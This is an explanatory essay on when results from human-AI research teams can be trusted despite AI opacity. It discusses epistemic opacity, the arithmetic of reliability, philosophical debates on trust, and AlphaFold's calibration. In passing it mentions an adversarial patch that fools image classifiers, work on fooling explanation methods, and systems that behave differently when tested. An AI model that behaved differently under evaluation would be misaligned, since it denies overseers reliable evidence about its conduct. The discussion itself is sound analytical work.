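# When the results of human-AI research teams can be trusted although no one can check the AI's process

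## Why is the output of a human-AI research team hard to vouch for?

A human-AI research team is a group of people and AI systems that jointly produce a research result. The AI systems are mostly *agents*, which are programs that run on a large language model, take an instruction in plain words and carry out many steps by themselves, such as searching databases, writing code and running it. To vouch for a result is to state that it is correct, be able to give grounds for saying so, and answer for it if it turns out to be wrong. Journals and readers expect authors to do this. Authors who work with agents often can't, or can do it only for their own share, for two reasons. Nobody can follow how the AI arrived at its output, and nobody on the team knows the whole result well enough to stand behind all of it. The second problem would remain even if the AI were perfectly transparent.

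### An invented example: the school-hours paper

Imagine that an epidemiologist, a statistician and a doctoral student wrote a paper on whether starting school later in the day reduces car crashes among teenage drivers. The epidemiologist had one agent search the literature; it went through 1,400 abstracts and kept 60. The student had a second agent write the code that joins crash records from forty counties to the dates when schools there changed their hours. The statistician used a third to fit the models and run the variations that a referee would ask for. A fourth turned the other three agents' files into a first draft, which all three people edited. They concluded that teenage drivers have 9% fewer crashes where school starts an hour later.

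Each person gave sensible instructions, looked over what came back and fixed what looked odd. Suppose a reader asks the epidemiologist whether the 9% is right. She has read about a third of the 60 papers, and she can't read the student's 6,000 lines of code. The student can, but he skimmed most of it because it ran and the totals looked plausible, and he trusts the statistician about the statistical model. The statistician understands the model but has never asked what the code does with a county that changed its hours in the middle of a year. None of them could explain why the first agent threw out the 1,340 abstracts.

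### A process nobody can follow

That last gap is a case of *epistemic opacity* ("epistemic" means "about knowledge"). The standard definition comes from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter to whether its output is justified. Opacity therefore depends on the person, and it can end. The student's code is opaque to the epidemiologist today, but it would stop being opaque if she spent a few months learning the programming language. Which elements matter can also vary with the person. One mathematician may need to see a step of a proof that another finds too trivial to count.

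Humphreys then defines a stronger kind. A process is *essentially* opaque to a person if that person's nature makes it impossible to know all of the relevant elements, however much they study. He had in mind simulations that do so many intricate calculations so quickly that people could not redo or follow them even by working together. The line between the two kinds may be less sharp than the definitions suggest. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees, and the school-hours paper supports this. The second agent left code that a patient programmer could read in full, while the first left a list of 60 papers, and the sorting that produced the list happened inside the language model.

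An engineer can inspect all the numbers and calculations that produce a language model's output, but they don't read as reasons for it. A weather simulation also has far too many steps to follow, but people wrote its equations, and a physicist can explain what each term stands for. A language model is a neural network, which contains billions of numbers that no person wrote. An automatic training procedure set them by repeatedly nudging each one in whichever direction made the network's outputs fit its training examples a little better. To produce a word, the computer performs a long series of multiplications and additions using these numbers. If an engineer printed out every number and every calculation, the printout would contain no line like "discard this abstract because the sample is too small".

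The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes a small round patch of jumbled colours designed by the computer scientist Tom Brown and his colleagues. When someone prints the patch and puts it in a scene, image classifiers label the photograph a toaster, more or less regardless of what else is in the picture. Brown's team hypothesises that because a classifier must pick one label for a picture that may show many things, it learns to detect the most conspicuous item, and the patch is more conspicuous than any real object. But as Koskinen remarks, it is not entirely clear why the attack works, and many such systems are black boxes to their developers as much as to their users. The school-hours team therefore has no expert to consult who knows why the agent dropped a given abstract. Researchers do have techniques for testing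 these systems and explaining some of their behaviour, but so far these give a partial view.

Language models also make it harder to guess where to look for errors. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam and Choi (2026) had 15 researchers think aloud as they explored literature with AI tools. The tools' output sounded equally confident whether or not the evidence was firm, so the participants found it hard to tell which statements most needed checking. They also had trouble tracing statements to their sources. With only 15 participants, eleven of them doctoral students, the study describes these difficulties well but can't show how common they are.

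### A result nobody knows whole

The other difficulty is *epistemic dependence*, which means holding a belief on grounds that someone or something else has and that one cannot check oneself. The epidemiologist depends in this way on the statistician, and both depend on the student. Koskinen traces the modern discussion to the philosopher John Hardwig, who pointed out in the 1980s that when a group divides up its research, no individual has the full justification for what the group finds. Either only the group knows the result, or its members know it partly by trusting one another. Large scientific collaborations faced this difficulty long before researchers could delegate work to AI agents.

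Either difficulty can occur without the other, though they are easy to confuse because in both cases a person doesn't know part of what happened. Humphreys noted the resemblance but added that the sources of the opacity are very different. If every agent in the example kept a complete log in plain English, nothing about the process would be hidden, but three busy people would still not have read the logs. A lone researcher who uses one opaque classifier to sort photographs may know everything about her study except how the classifier sorted them.

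Agents increase the volume of work that a team has to check. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) gave three teams of four researchers 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper with AI assistants, including ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A silent observer in each team noted what became of the AI's contributions. Of 33 logged interactions, the observers marked one as accepted, five as modified and none as rejected, and recorded no decision for the other 27. That doesn't prove that nobody evaluated those 27, since somebody may have decided privately or the observer may have fallen behind. Two of the teams admitted that they had pressed on when they should have been vetting, and one switched the AI off to design its experiment.

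Much of the work in that session also happened privately between one person and one AI. In one team, Claude drafted a summary of the hypotheses full of unexplained acronyms, which the other members struggled to understand. All this is weak evidence about AI itself, because there was no team without AI to compare with, and a 100-minute deadline would tempt anyone to skip the checking. Still, the mechanism is plausible, because reading a text closely enough to catch a wrong claim takes a person far longer than generating it with AI.

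Office workers may also have more AI output than they can read in full. In an internal study published in October 2026, Anthropic estimated that reading everything produced in interactive Claude sessions could take some of its teams more than half of the working week, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). Setting up, directing and supervising the AI rose from 10% of such sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. People in that position will read selectively, as the student in the example did when he skimmed most of his agent's code.

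### Trust, reliance and reliability

Someone who can't check a result has to rely on its source or trust it. *Reliance* is acting on the expectation that something will perform. *Trust*, in the stricter sense that philosophers of science tend to use, also means holding the trusted party answerable. Koskinen's test, taken from the philosopher Annette Baier, is whether a failure would be a betrayal or only a disappointment. If the statistician made up a number, he has betrayed his co-authors, and they can demand an explanation and take their names off the paper. If the code silently drops six counties, they have a bug but have not been betrayed. In this sense, the three researchers trust each other and rely on their agents.

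Whether it is sensible to rely on something depends a good deal on its *reliability*, which is the share of its outputs, of a stated kind and under stated conditions, that are correct. Reliability can vary widely between kinds of output. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on the company's own use of coding agents, estimates that the agents succeed without human help 79% of the time at monitoring the training runs of new models, 35% at launching such runs and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users. A single average for "research tasks" would mislead someone who needs serving code. Reliability can also vary with conditions. An image classifier that is right about nearly every ordinary photograph can be wrong about nearly every photograph with Brown's patch in it.

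Reliability belongs to a process, while correctness belongs to a single result. Suppose that the student's agent gets 98% of jobs like this one right. The join between crash records and school dates in *this* paper is still either right or wrong, and the 98% doesn't tell the student which. (Nor does a correct result show that the process was any good. A sloppy analysis can land on the true number.)

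### Twenty parts at 98%

Ninety-eight per cent sounds comfortable. The trouble is that a research result is rarely one job. The 9% in the school-hours paper depends on the search terms, the screening of abstracts, the removal of duplicate crash records, the matching of county codes, the date of each change in school hours, the treatment of missing ages, the choice of comparison counties, the model, and so on. Say there are 20 such parts, that the conclusion needs every one of them, that each is 98% likely to be right, and that they fail independently of one another. The chance that all 20 are right is then

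0.98 × 0.98 × … × 0.98 (20 times) = 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

So there is about a one-in-three chance that something the conclusion needs is wrong. For the whole to be 95% likely to be right, each part would have to be about 99.7% likely to be right. With 35 parts at 98% each, the chance that all are right drops below one half.

If the three authors split the 20 parts seven, seven and six, each can honestly report an 87% or 89% chance that everything in their own share is right. Those figures don't sound alarming, but the chance that the whole paper is right is the product of the three, 67%, and no one knows enough of the paper to notice. One conscientious author can't fix this alone. Even if the epidemiologist checks her seven parts until she is certain of them, the other 13 leave only a 77% chance that the paper is right.

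The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but real errors often share a cause. All four agents might run on the same language model, for example, and have the same blind spots. The result depends less on this assumption than one might think. Whatever the pattern of errors, the chance that at least one part is wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, 20 × 2% = 40%, so the chance that all are right is at least 60%. If the parts only ever fail all together, it is 98%. A more serious qualification is that the calculation applies only to the parts the paper's conclusion needs, where a mistake would overturn it. Plenty of mistakes in a real paper are harmless; a duplicate record or two won't change the 9% much. Someone has to know the whole paper fairly well to tell which parts the conclusion needs.

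### How much of the work AI now does

These problems matter because AI agents now do a substantial share of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the companies' own measurements. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervised; it did not work with full autonomy in any of the areas Anthropic measured. At OpenAI, agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) gives OpenAI's September count, in which its research organisation logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour.

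These numbers call for caution, and not only because the companies have an interest in them. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built its index from internal work records such as Slack messages. An agent-workday measures how long software was busy, not how much useful work it did. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* repeats a caveat from OpenAI's report that assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct. All the figures come from AI companies, which probably use AI most heavily; an epidemiology department may use it far less.

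Outsiders can't easily check them either. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, got unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. Readers of the assessment are therefore in roughly the epidemiologist's position, with a conclusion whose grounds only other people can see. Anthropic could still lift the redactions, but no one can recover the abstracts that the first agent discarded, and three people who receive 3.1 agent-workdays of output for each day they work won't read everything else. Trust in the results therefore has to rest on evidence other than an inspection of the process.

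## Must someone be able to answer for the AI before its results can be relied on?

The epidemiologist in the school-hours paper accepts most of the analysis on grounds that only her colleagues or their agents have. Philosophers disagree about when that is reasonable. One answer is what Koskinen calls the *necessary trust view*, which she says is largely accepted among philosophers who study how scientists produce knowledge together. On this view, the epidemiologist needs someone she can hold answerable for each part she can't check. An AI agent can't be held answerable, so even its accurate output is a problem unless some person can answer for it. The opposing view is that she needs only good evidence that the agent gets this kind of work right.

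### Why colleagues must be honest as well as competent

The necessary trust view goes back to two papers that John Hardwig published in 1985 and 1991. Each member of a team lacks part of the justification for its result and has to rely on trust in colleagues for that part, unless only the team as a whole can be said to know the result. As Koskinen reports the argument, this trust has to extend to colleagues' character, because nobody can double-check everything they do. Members have to trust that their colleagues did the work they report and report it truthfully. Hardwig concluded that the trustworthiness of a community's members is "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

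One reason for the epidemiologist to consider the statistician's character as well as his record is that people can behave differently when nobody is looking. A thermometer can't, so she can rely on it because it has been right before. A statistician whose published models have all held up might still invent a number for an appendix that no referee will open. His record covers work that somebody checked, and she can use it to judge his unchecked work only if he is honest in both.

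Torsten Wilholt, whom Koskinen also discusses, gives another reason. Researchers constantly make *value decisions*, choices that depend on what matters to people as well as on the data. The statistician has to decide how strong the evidence must be before the team claims that later school hours prevent crashes. If he accepts weak evidence, thousands of families may change their routines for nothing. If he demands strong evidence, teenagers may go on having crashes that later hours would have prevented. No one can tell from the crash records which mistake is worse, so his co-authors have to trust him to weigh the two acceptably.

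Scientists reduce how much they must take on trust by reviewing each other's papers, training their students in accepted methods and keeping records that others can inspect later. But reviewers can be careless and record-keepers can lie, so some trust is still necessary.

### Koskinen's argument about AI

Instruments don't normally threaten the necessary trust view. A biologist who can't explain how her microscope works can trust the people who designed it, as someone who crosses a bridge trusts the engineers. Koskinen's 2023 argument is that AI breaks this arrangement:

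1. When scientists depend on something they can't check, their dependence is acceptable only if they have good reason to trust someone who is responsible for it.
2. Only a being that can take responsibility for its choices can be trusted in this sense. An AI system can't, so the trust has to go to a person who answers for the system.
3. To take full, informed responsibility for an instrument, a person must be able to grasp how it works, including any value decisions in its workings.
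4. Many AI systems are essentially opaque, so that no human being can grasp this. That includes their developers.
5. So nobody stands behind the output of these systems as the designers of a microscope stand behind the microscope.

She concludes that the accepted account of trust in science doesn't fit what scientists now do, and that nobody has a satisfactory replacement. She doesn't claim that results obtained with AI are false or that scientists should stop using it. She also limits the problem to cases where AI output serves as evidence. If an agent had only suggested that school hours might affect crashes, and people had then tested the idea themselves, the agent's opacity would have done no harm. But in the school-hours paper, agents did the searching, joining and fitting, so her argument applies to nearly all of it.

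A researcher and her AI might be treated as a single knower, for which the researcher answers. Koskinen considers several versions of this idea. Palermos and Pritchard allow an instrument to be part of a knower as long as the human part is in a position to respond when something goes wrong. A scientist would notice if a classifier labelled a seagull a toaster, but might well miss a subtler mistake. Andy Clark drops the demand for monitoring, since people don't monitor their own memories either. Koskinen replies that science doesn't simply trust memory. Historians know how memory fails and don't accept a recollection as evidence without question. A researcher who remembers something has to back it up with grounds that others can inspect, and there may be no such grounds for what the AI contributes.

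### Can developers answer for what they can't trace?

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, attacks the premise that taking responsibility for a system requires grasping how it works. He thinks a weaker requirement is enough. Developers have to be able to design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. His main argument is that the stronger requirement would rule out human science too:

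1. Nobody fully grasps the processes in a researcher's mind that lead to a conclusion, and that includes the researcher.
2. If answering for a conclusion required such a grasp, nobody could answer for any researcher's conclusions.
3. That is absurd, so answering for a conclusion can't require it.

He adds the example of a three-year-old. Parents are commonly liable for the damage their son causes, although they often don't understand why he did it and his brain is more complicated than any existing AI. This example is weaker because parents who answer for a broken window by paying for it aren't vouching for their son's account of how it broke.

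Koskinen drew a similar line that spring when she replied to Peters's charge that her view frees AI companies from responsibility. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, quotes her as saying that developers are morally, and in some cases legally, responsible for tools for which they can't take *informed epistemic* responsibility. He objects that developers choose the training data and the tests, and can retrain a model when it attends to the wrong things, so they are responsible for the quality of its output as well as for the harm it does. He also suggests that such responsibility comes in degrees. An ordinary scientist can answer for a conclusion despite some uncertainty about it.

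Peters is right that developers can be to blame for poor testing, but someone can be to blame for a bad process without being able to say whether a given output is right. Even if the company behind the school-hours agents can show that its agents usually join records correctly, it can't vouch for this particular join, which the paper's authors must do.

He also suggests avoiding the problem by using transparent models. When the data come as a table of meaningful quantities, simple models that a person can read often predict about as well as opaque ones. The statistician could follow this advice when he chooses his model of the crash rates. It doesn't help with the first agent, because no simple model that a person can read will sort 1,400 abstracts by what they mean.

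The comparison with human minds is harder to dismiss, though Koskinen had partly anticipated it in 2023. Science requires a public justification for a claim, meaning reasons that others can inspect, but this doesn't have to describe how the scientist came to believe the claim. A mathematician can dream up a theorem, and her colleagues won't care about the dream if she publishes a proof. The opacity of her mind is therefore harmless, whereas an opaque AI system may provide only an answer. If so, the dispute is about whether anyone can supply public reasons for that answer afterwards.

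### Can explanation methods supply the missing reasons?

Peters thinks they can, at least in principle. *Explanation methods* are programs meant to show, after the fact, which features of an input mattered to an opaque model's output. He mentions two popular ones, LIME and SHAP. LIME takes one input, makes many slightly altered copies, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula that holds roughly for inputs close to the original. SHAP gives each feature a share of the credit for the output, based on how much the output changes when that feature is added to various combinations of the others. Developers can use either to see whether a person's sex or race, for example, affected a classification.

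Koskinen replied that such an analysis doesn't give other researchers everything they need to judge whether a result is valid. Peters answers that if "everything they need" includes an accurate account of the inner process, human scientists can't provide it either, and if it don't, opacity is no longer the problem. He imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She supports her diagnosis by citing the amyloid plaques (clumps of protein typical of the disease), her training on thousands of scans, and the high accuracy of her past diagnoses. He argues that if this is enough from her, a model with an explanation method attached can provide much the same.

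But the plaques are evidence about the patient, and a second radiologist can assess them. An explanation method gives information about the model, namely which parts of the scan changed its output. If those parts show plaques, the second radiologist has a public reason for the diagnosis, which is a good reason even if the method misdescribed the model. If they show nothing that a radiologist would recognise as a sign of disease, even a perfectly faithful explanation gives no reason to believe the diagnosis. The dilemma can therefore be avoided, because public reasons needn't describe the inner process. Opacity still matters when nobody can find any other reason for the answer the process yields.

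Faithful explanations are more useful for catching mistakes than for ruling them out. If an explanation method showed that the first agent had dropped abstracts mainly because they used British spelling, the team would know that something was wrong with the search. But the team couldn't conclude from a sensible-looking explanation that the search was sound, because the method might have missed the feature that mattered.

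How often the methods miss such features is partly an open empirical question. Peters concedes that no single method is foolproof, and cites work by Dylan Slack and colleagues on fooling both LIME and SHAP. He recommends using several methods together and then testing their findings, for instance by masking the highlighted features to see whether the model's performance drops. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), which agrees with him that such explanations are valuable, also acknowledges that recent empirical studies have found limitations in the current methods. Peters's conditions for trusting developers include independent verification, collaboration with scientists in the field, continued monitoring and "sufficiently" faithful explanations, and he admits that current methods may have a long way to go.

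### Ortmann's counterexample

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, thinks that scientists can rely on an AI system even if nobody understands it. His example is AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Nobody understands everything it learned in training, yet scientists reasonably rely on it. According to Ortmann, relying on an opaque system depends on two conditions. Compelling empirical tests must have shown that the system is reliable in the context at hand, and the researchers who ran those tests must be trustworthy and have done them adequately.

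He therefore denies the premise that someone must be able to understand the system to answer for it. His slogan is that reliability is necessary and trust is not, but he keeps more of Hardwig than this might suggest. A tester who compares predicted shapes with measured ones could fudge the comparison, so her honesty matters as much as the statistician's. But no part of the comparison is essentially opaque, so she can understand all of it, publish it, and answer for any mistakes. This is the most effective reply to Koskinen because it identifies a responsible person without assuming that anyone can follow the network.

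Testing an AI's predictions requires something to compare them with. Biologists have spent decades measuring protein structures, so predicted structures can be checked against those measurements, but nobody has a similar set of known effects for testing the agents that study school hours. The team could test smaller parts of the work, such as the screening of abstracts, by reading a random sample of the abstracts the agent rejected.

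Testing also deals with some of the value decisions that worry Koskinen. The team could decide to accept losing at most one relevant abstract in fifty, and then measure whether the agent stays within that limit. People would then have chosen the trade-off and could defend it. Testing could still miss a pattern that nobody thought to test for. For example, the agent might lose few relevant abstracts overall, but most of those might come from poor countries.

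AlphaFold also bears on Hardwig's question of who has the knowledge. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) lists three claims that can't all be true: AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge; predictions count as scientific knowledge only if one can derive them from established scientific principles; and scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque. The paper keeps the first two and rejects the third, drawing on Alexander Bird's view that scientific knowledge need not belong to any individual. This view resembles the option in Hardwig's argument that only the group knows. It may explain how a community can know what no member can justify, but a member deciding whether to use a prediction still needs some evidence that it is right.

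### Is reliability enough?

Koskinen describes a general position of this kind, which Durán and Formanek worked out in 2018. Their *computational reliabilism* builds on Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. They argue that scientists may rely on an opaque computation as long as they can show that it consistently gives reliable results, and they name several sources of evidence. Verification and validation check that a program computes what its builders intended and that its results match the world. Robustness analysis tests whether a result holds when researchers vary the assumptions. The other sources are the record of successes and failures and the knowledge of experts.

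Three checks on the school-hours paper would not require seeing inside the agents. The student could run the code on invented crash records for which he knows the right answer, the statistician could swap in different comparison counties, and the epidemiologist could ask whether 9% is a plausible size for the effect.

Durán and Formanek require the sources of evidence to be reliable themselves, and this requirement is the easiest part of their position to get wrong in practice. Suppose the student asks the same agent to write both the code and the invented records. If the agent has misunderstood how to handle a county that changed its hours mid-year, it may build the misunderstanding into both, and the code will pass the test on those records.

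Koskinen objects that the account leaves out trust and responsibility altogether. By itself, this shows only that the account conflicts with the necessary trust view, which won't matter to someone who rejects that view. But the account still needs honest people, because each piece of evidence rests on somebody's report that they ran a test and got a certain result, and most readers will have to take their word for it. Ortmann's demand for trustworthy testers fills this gap.

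### Instrument or expert?

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, the technique behind large neural networks. But he argues that the familiar explanations of what justifies them all fail.

He first argues that a good test record doesn't justify reliance by itself. Two models can score equally well on test data and then behave very differently in use, and events that look too rare to worry about may turn out to be fairly common. Because the models are opaque, scientists can seldom tell in advance where a given one will fail.

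Duede distinguishes two kinds of instrument that people rely on, and argues that a neural network is neither. The first kind depends on a physical process. In a Geiger counter, for example, radiation sets off a cascade of electrons in a gas, and the device registers the resulting charge. The user doesn't have to understand the process. Galileo kept improving his telescopes although nobody at the time could properly explain how lenses magnify. The second kind, which includes computer simulations, depends on theory, and people know which principles the program applies and when those principles hold. In a neural network, he argues, no physical process ties the output directly to the thing it describes, and nobody knows what principles, if any, the network's numbers embody.

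The contrast with physical instruments may be less deep than he suggests. Galileo could rely on his telescope, although it was also opaque, because he had tried it on things he could check. A network whose numbers are fixed is also quite stable, since the same input yields the same output unless its operators add some randomness. But its users can't safely infer from tests how it will handle the inputs between them. Mercury expands smoothly, so a thermometer that is right at 20 and at 30 degrees will be about right at 25. With a network, two successes on similar inputs are much weaker evidence about a third input that lies between them. On this account, the physics matters because the user can infer from it how far a test result extends. Žliobaitė (2025) keeps the comparison with instruments and calls AI methods "learned measurement instruments", while accepting that they challenge classical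 assumptions about measurement, uncertainty and responsibility.

The remaining possibility is that scientists rely on a neural network as they rely on an expert. Duede objects that experts are reliable because they have good reasons for what they claim, and that scientists don't relate to a network's inner process as they do to an expert's reasoning. He was writing in 2022 about models that predict and classify. The agents in the school-hours paper can write out reasons on request, so they seem more like experts. But if the epidemiologist can assess those reasons herself, she doesn't need to treat the agent as an expert, because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it. Otherwise, she needs evidence that the agent tends to be right, which fluent reasons don't provide. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) explores a more cautious version of the idea,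 in which we model AI systems as if they were people giving testimony.

Duede concludes that reliance on AI needs a new kind of justification. He may be right, but his argument shows at most that each familiar kind is insufficient by itself. Test results, explanations of particular outputs and the judgement of people in the field might still justify reliance when combined, which is roughly what Durán and Formanek propose.

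### Trusting the organisation behind the AI

Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven (2025), in *Foundation models for research*, reserve trust for people and the organisations they work in, and speak only of relying on AI models and agents. If scientists speak of trusting a model, they argue, it becomes less clear who is responsible when the model is wrong.

They consider two accounts of what trust adds to reliance. On Annette Baier's account, it adds goodwill, because the trusted person cares about what you care about. On Katherine Hawley's account, it adds a commitment. Passengers can trust a pilot who has no particular feelings about them, because she committed herself to flying them safely when she took the job. Hawley's account suits a company better, since a company can make commitments even if it is odd to speak of its goodwill.

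But a company that sells a general-purpose agent hasn't thereby promised that the agent will join forty counties' crash records correctly. If the student promised his co-authors a correct join, the commitment is his, whichever tool he used. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a company has kept the promises it did make. Bruynseels and colleagues describe a double black box, in which the model is opaque by nature and its owner keeps further details secret. When Google DeepMind released AlphaFold3, it withheld the code for six months. The company could have ended that secrecy at any time, so the secrecy is no excuse for failing to answer scientists' questions.

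### Which disagreements are about the word "trust"?

Baron claims that people can appropriately trust an AI system that nobody can explain, given sound evidence from past performance. Fan replies that its opacity disqualifies it, and Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. Little of this dispute remains if "trust" is replaced with "rely on for good reasons". If trust requires someone who could betray you, no present AI system qualifies, even a transparent one. Opacity is an obstacle to well-founded reliance only so far as it weakens the evidence. The choice between these meanings affects whom people blame when something goes wrong, which is why Bruynseels and colleagues care about it, but not how likely a result is to be correct.

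Koskinen and Ortmann still disagree after the substitution, because they could accept the same test results and differ over whether tests by honest people are enough when nobody understands the system. Evidence could narrow the disagreement. Koskinen's demand would look wise if researchers who study the inner workings of AI systems regularly found serious errors that careful testing had missed, and too strict if they rarely did. For now, requiring someone to understand the whole system seems too strict, because it would also have ruled out relying on Galileo's telescope. But someone must be able to answer for the tests and for the decision to use the system on this particular job.

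The other remaining disputes are more plainly about evidence. Peters and Koskinen disagree partly about how faithfully explanation methods identify the features a model used, which researchers can measure. Duede questions how much a record of past success shows about other cases. Suppose the epidemiologist reads 100 of the 1,340 abstracts that the first agent dropped and finds no mistakes. How much she can conclude about the other 1,240 depends on how she picked the 100, and how much she can conclude about the agent's next search depends on how similar it is to this one.

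## When does a track record justify relying on an opaque system?

Suppose the epidemiologist picks her 100 rejected abstracts at random, reads each one closely, and agrees with the agent every time. She still doesn't know how the agent sorted them. But if it often rejected good papers, she would probably have found one, so she has learned something about its error rate and can work out how much with a short calculation.

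### What a clean run of checks shows

Say that the agent gets a share *p* of its rejections wrong. A randomly chosen rejection is then right with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 5%, 60 checks would all come out clean with probability 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046, a little less than one time in twenty. After 60 clean checks she can therefore rule out an error rate of 5% at the usual standard of 95% confidence, but she can't rule out 4%. To get the limit for any number of checks, she looks for the p at which a clean run has a probability of exactly 0.05:

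(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended using it when n is above 30. They were writing for surgeons who had never seen a particular complication and might conclude that they never would. The 95% means that an agent with an error rate above the limit would pass the test less than one time in twenty. It isn't the probability that this agent's error rate is below the limit, which would also depend on what else the epidemiologist knows about the agent.

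Her 100 clean checks give a limit of 3%, or about 40 of the 1,340 rejected abstracts. The agent kept only 60, so even if all of those are relevant, the search might have missed two-fifths of the relevant papers. If the team wants to lose at most one relevant abstract in fifty, it can lose only one in total. To be 95% confident that the agent hadn't lost two or more, she would have to read about 1,040 of the 1,340 rejections and find nothing wrong, so she might as well read them all.

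For the paper as a whole to be reliable, each of its 20 parts needed to be about 99.7% likely to be right. Showing that an error rate is below 0.3% takes about 1,000 checks with no mistakes, and the team would need a separate series of checks for each kind of part. If one of n checks finds a mistake, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so after one mistake in 60 checks the error rate could be nearly 8%.

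### When the record stops applying

The calculation assumes that she drew the sample at random, that the outputs she wants to rely on are of the same kind as those she checked, that the system hasn't changed since, and that she can tell a right answer from a wrong one. All four assumptions can be hard to satisfy in research.

Random sampling is the easiest to arrange, but people tend to check whatever is convenient. If the student checks the join only for the few counties he knows best, those may also have the tidiest records, and he would learn little about the rest from sixty clean checks. He can fix this by having a computer pick the counties at random, but it can pick only from outputs that already exist, so the sample can't include next year's work.

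To rely on the agent for her next search, the epidemiologist has to assume that the next search is like this one. But researchers choose questions because nobody has answered them, so the next search will differ somewhat. She also has to decide which past tasks count as the same kind. "Screening abstracts" covers thousands of cases, many of them much easier than hers, while "screening abstracts about school hours and car crashes" covers hardly any. The more narrowly she defines the task, the fewer past checks she can use, and there is no formula for how narrow the definition should be. The choice can matter a great deal. For example, OpenAI's agents did far better at monitoring training runs than at launching them, but an outsider might have counted both as the same kind of task.

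Companies replace their models within months. A team that fully checks ten jobs a month needs half a year to collect 60 clean checks, and by then the agent may be running on a different model. The new model is probably better on average, but it may not be better at a particular kind of task. Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, compared two versions of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, in the same contest. By the official ranking, the newer version did better than the older one on easier proteins but not on harder ones, so the older version's record would have been only a rough guide to how well the newer one worked.

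The last assumption is that the epidemiologist recognises every wrong rejection she checks. If she overlooks half of them, 60 clean checks are consistent with an error rate of up to 10% instead of 5%. She can make up for this by reading twice as many abstracts, but extra reading doesn't help with a kind of mistake she never recognises. A clean record is even weaker evidence for a system that behaves differently when someone is testing it.

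### AlphaFold as the best case

AlphaFold comes unusually close to meeting these conditions. *AlphaFold two years on*, a 2024 review by Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool of Google DeepMind, describes CASP, a blind contest held since 1994 in which entrants predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not revealed. Before 2020, predictions rarely scored above 90 on GDT_TS, the contest's measure of how well a prediction matches experiment. A prediction that scores about 90 is roughly as good as a measurement. In 2020, AlphaFold2 scored above 90 for most of the contest's proteins.

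The 2024 round, which *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* summarises, had 101 targets from 56 research groups, and independent assessors judged the entries. A developer can't train a model on answers that nobody has published, and can't quietly leave out the proteins it did badly on. DeepMind also ran a larger test of its own, and *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, the paper that introduced AlphaFold2, reports that the accuracy held up on a large sample of structures added to the public archive after the training data ended.

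A user studying one protein needs more than the average accuracy over many proteins, so AlphaFold gives every residue (one amino-acid unit of the protein chain) a confidence score from 0 to 100. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains where the score comes from. If the true structure is known, one can measure the share of neighbouring atoms whose distances the prediction gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, and average the four shares. (An ångström, written Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre; bonded atoms are typically 1 or 2 Å apart.) During training, part of the network learned to estimate this average from the network's internal numbers. For a new protein, it makes the same estimate without a true structure to compare with.

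Such a score is useful if it is *calibrated*, meaning that predictions with a given score are about as accurate as the score indicates. DeepMind tested this on 10,215 protein chains kept out of the training data, and *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* calls the score well calibrated. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compares predictions with crystal structures that other laboratories deposited between December 2021 and May 2022. The errors in the table are distances between the predicted and measured positions of each residue's central carbon atom. The last row compares pairs of measured structures of the same protein in differently packed crystals.

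| Confidence score | Median error | Residues off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two measured structures | 0.3 Å | 5% |

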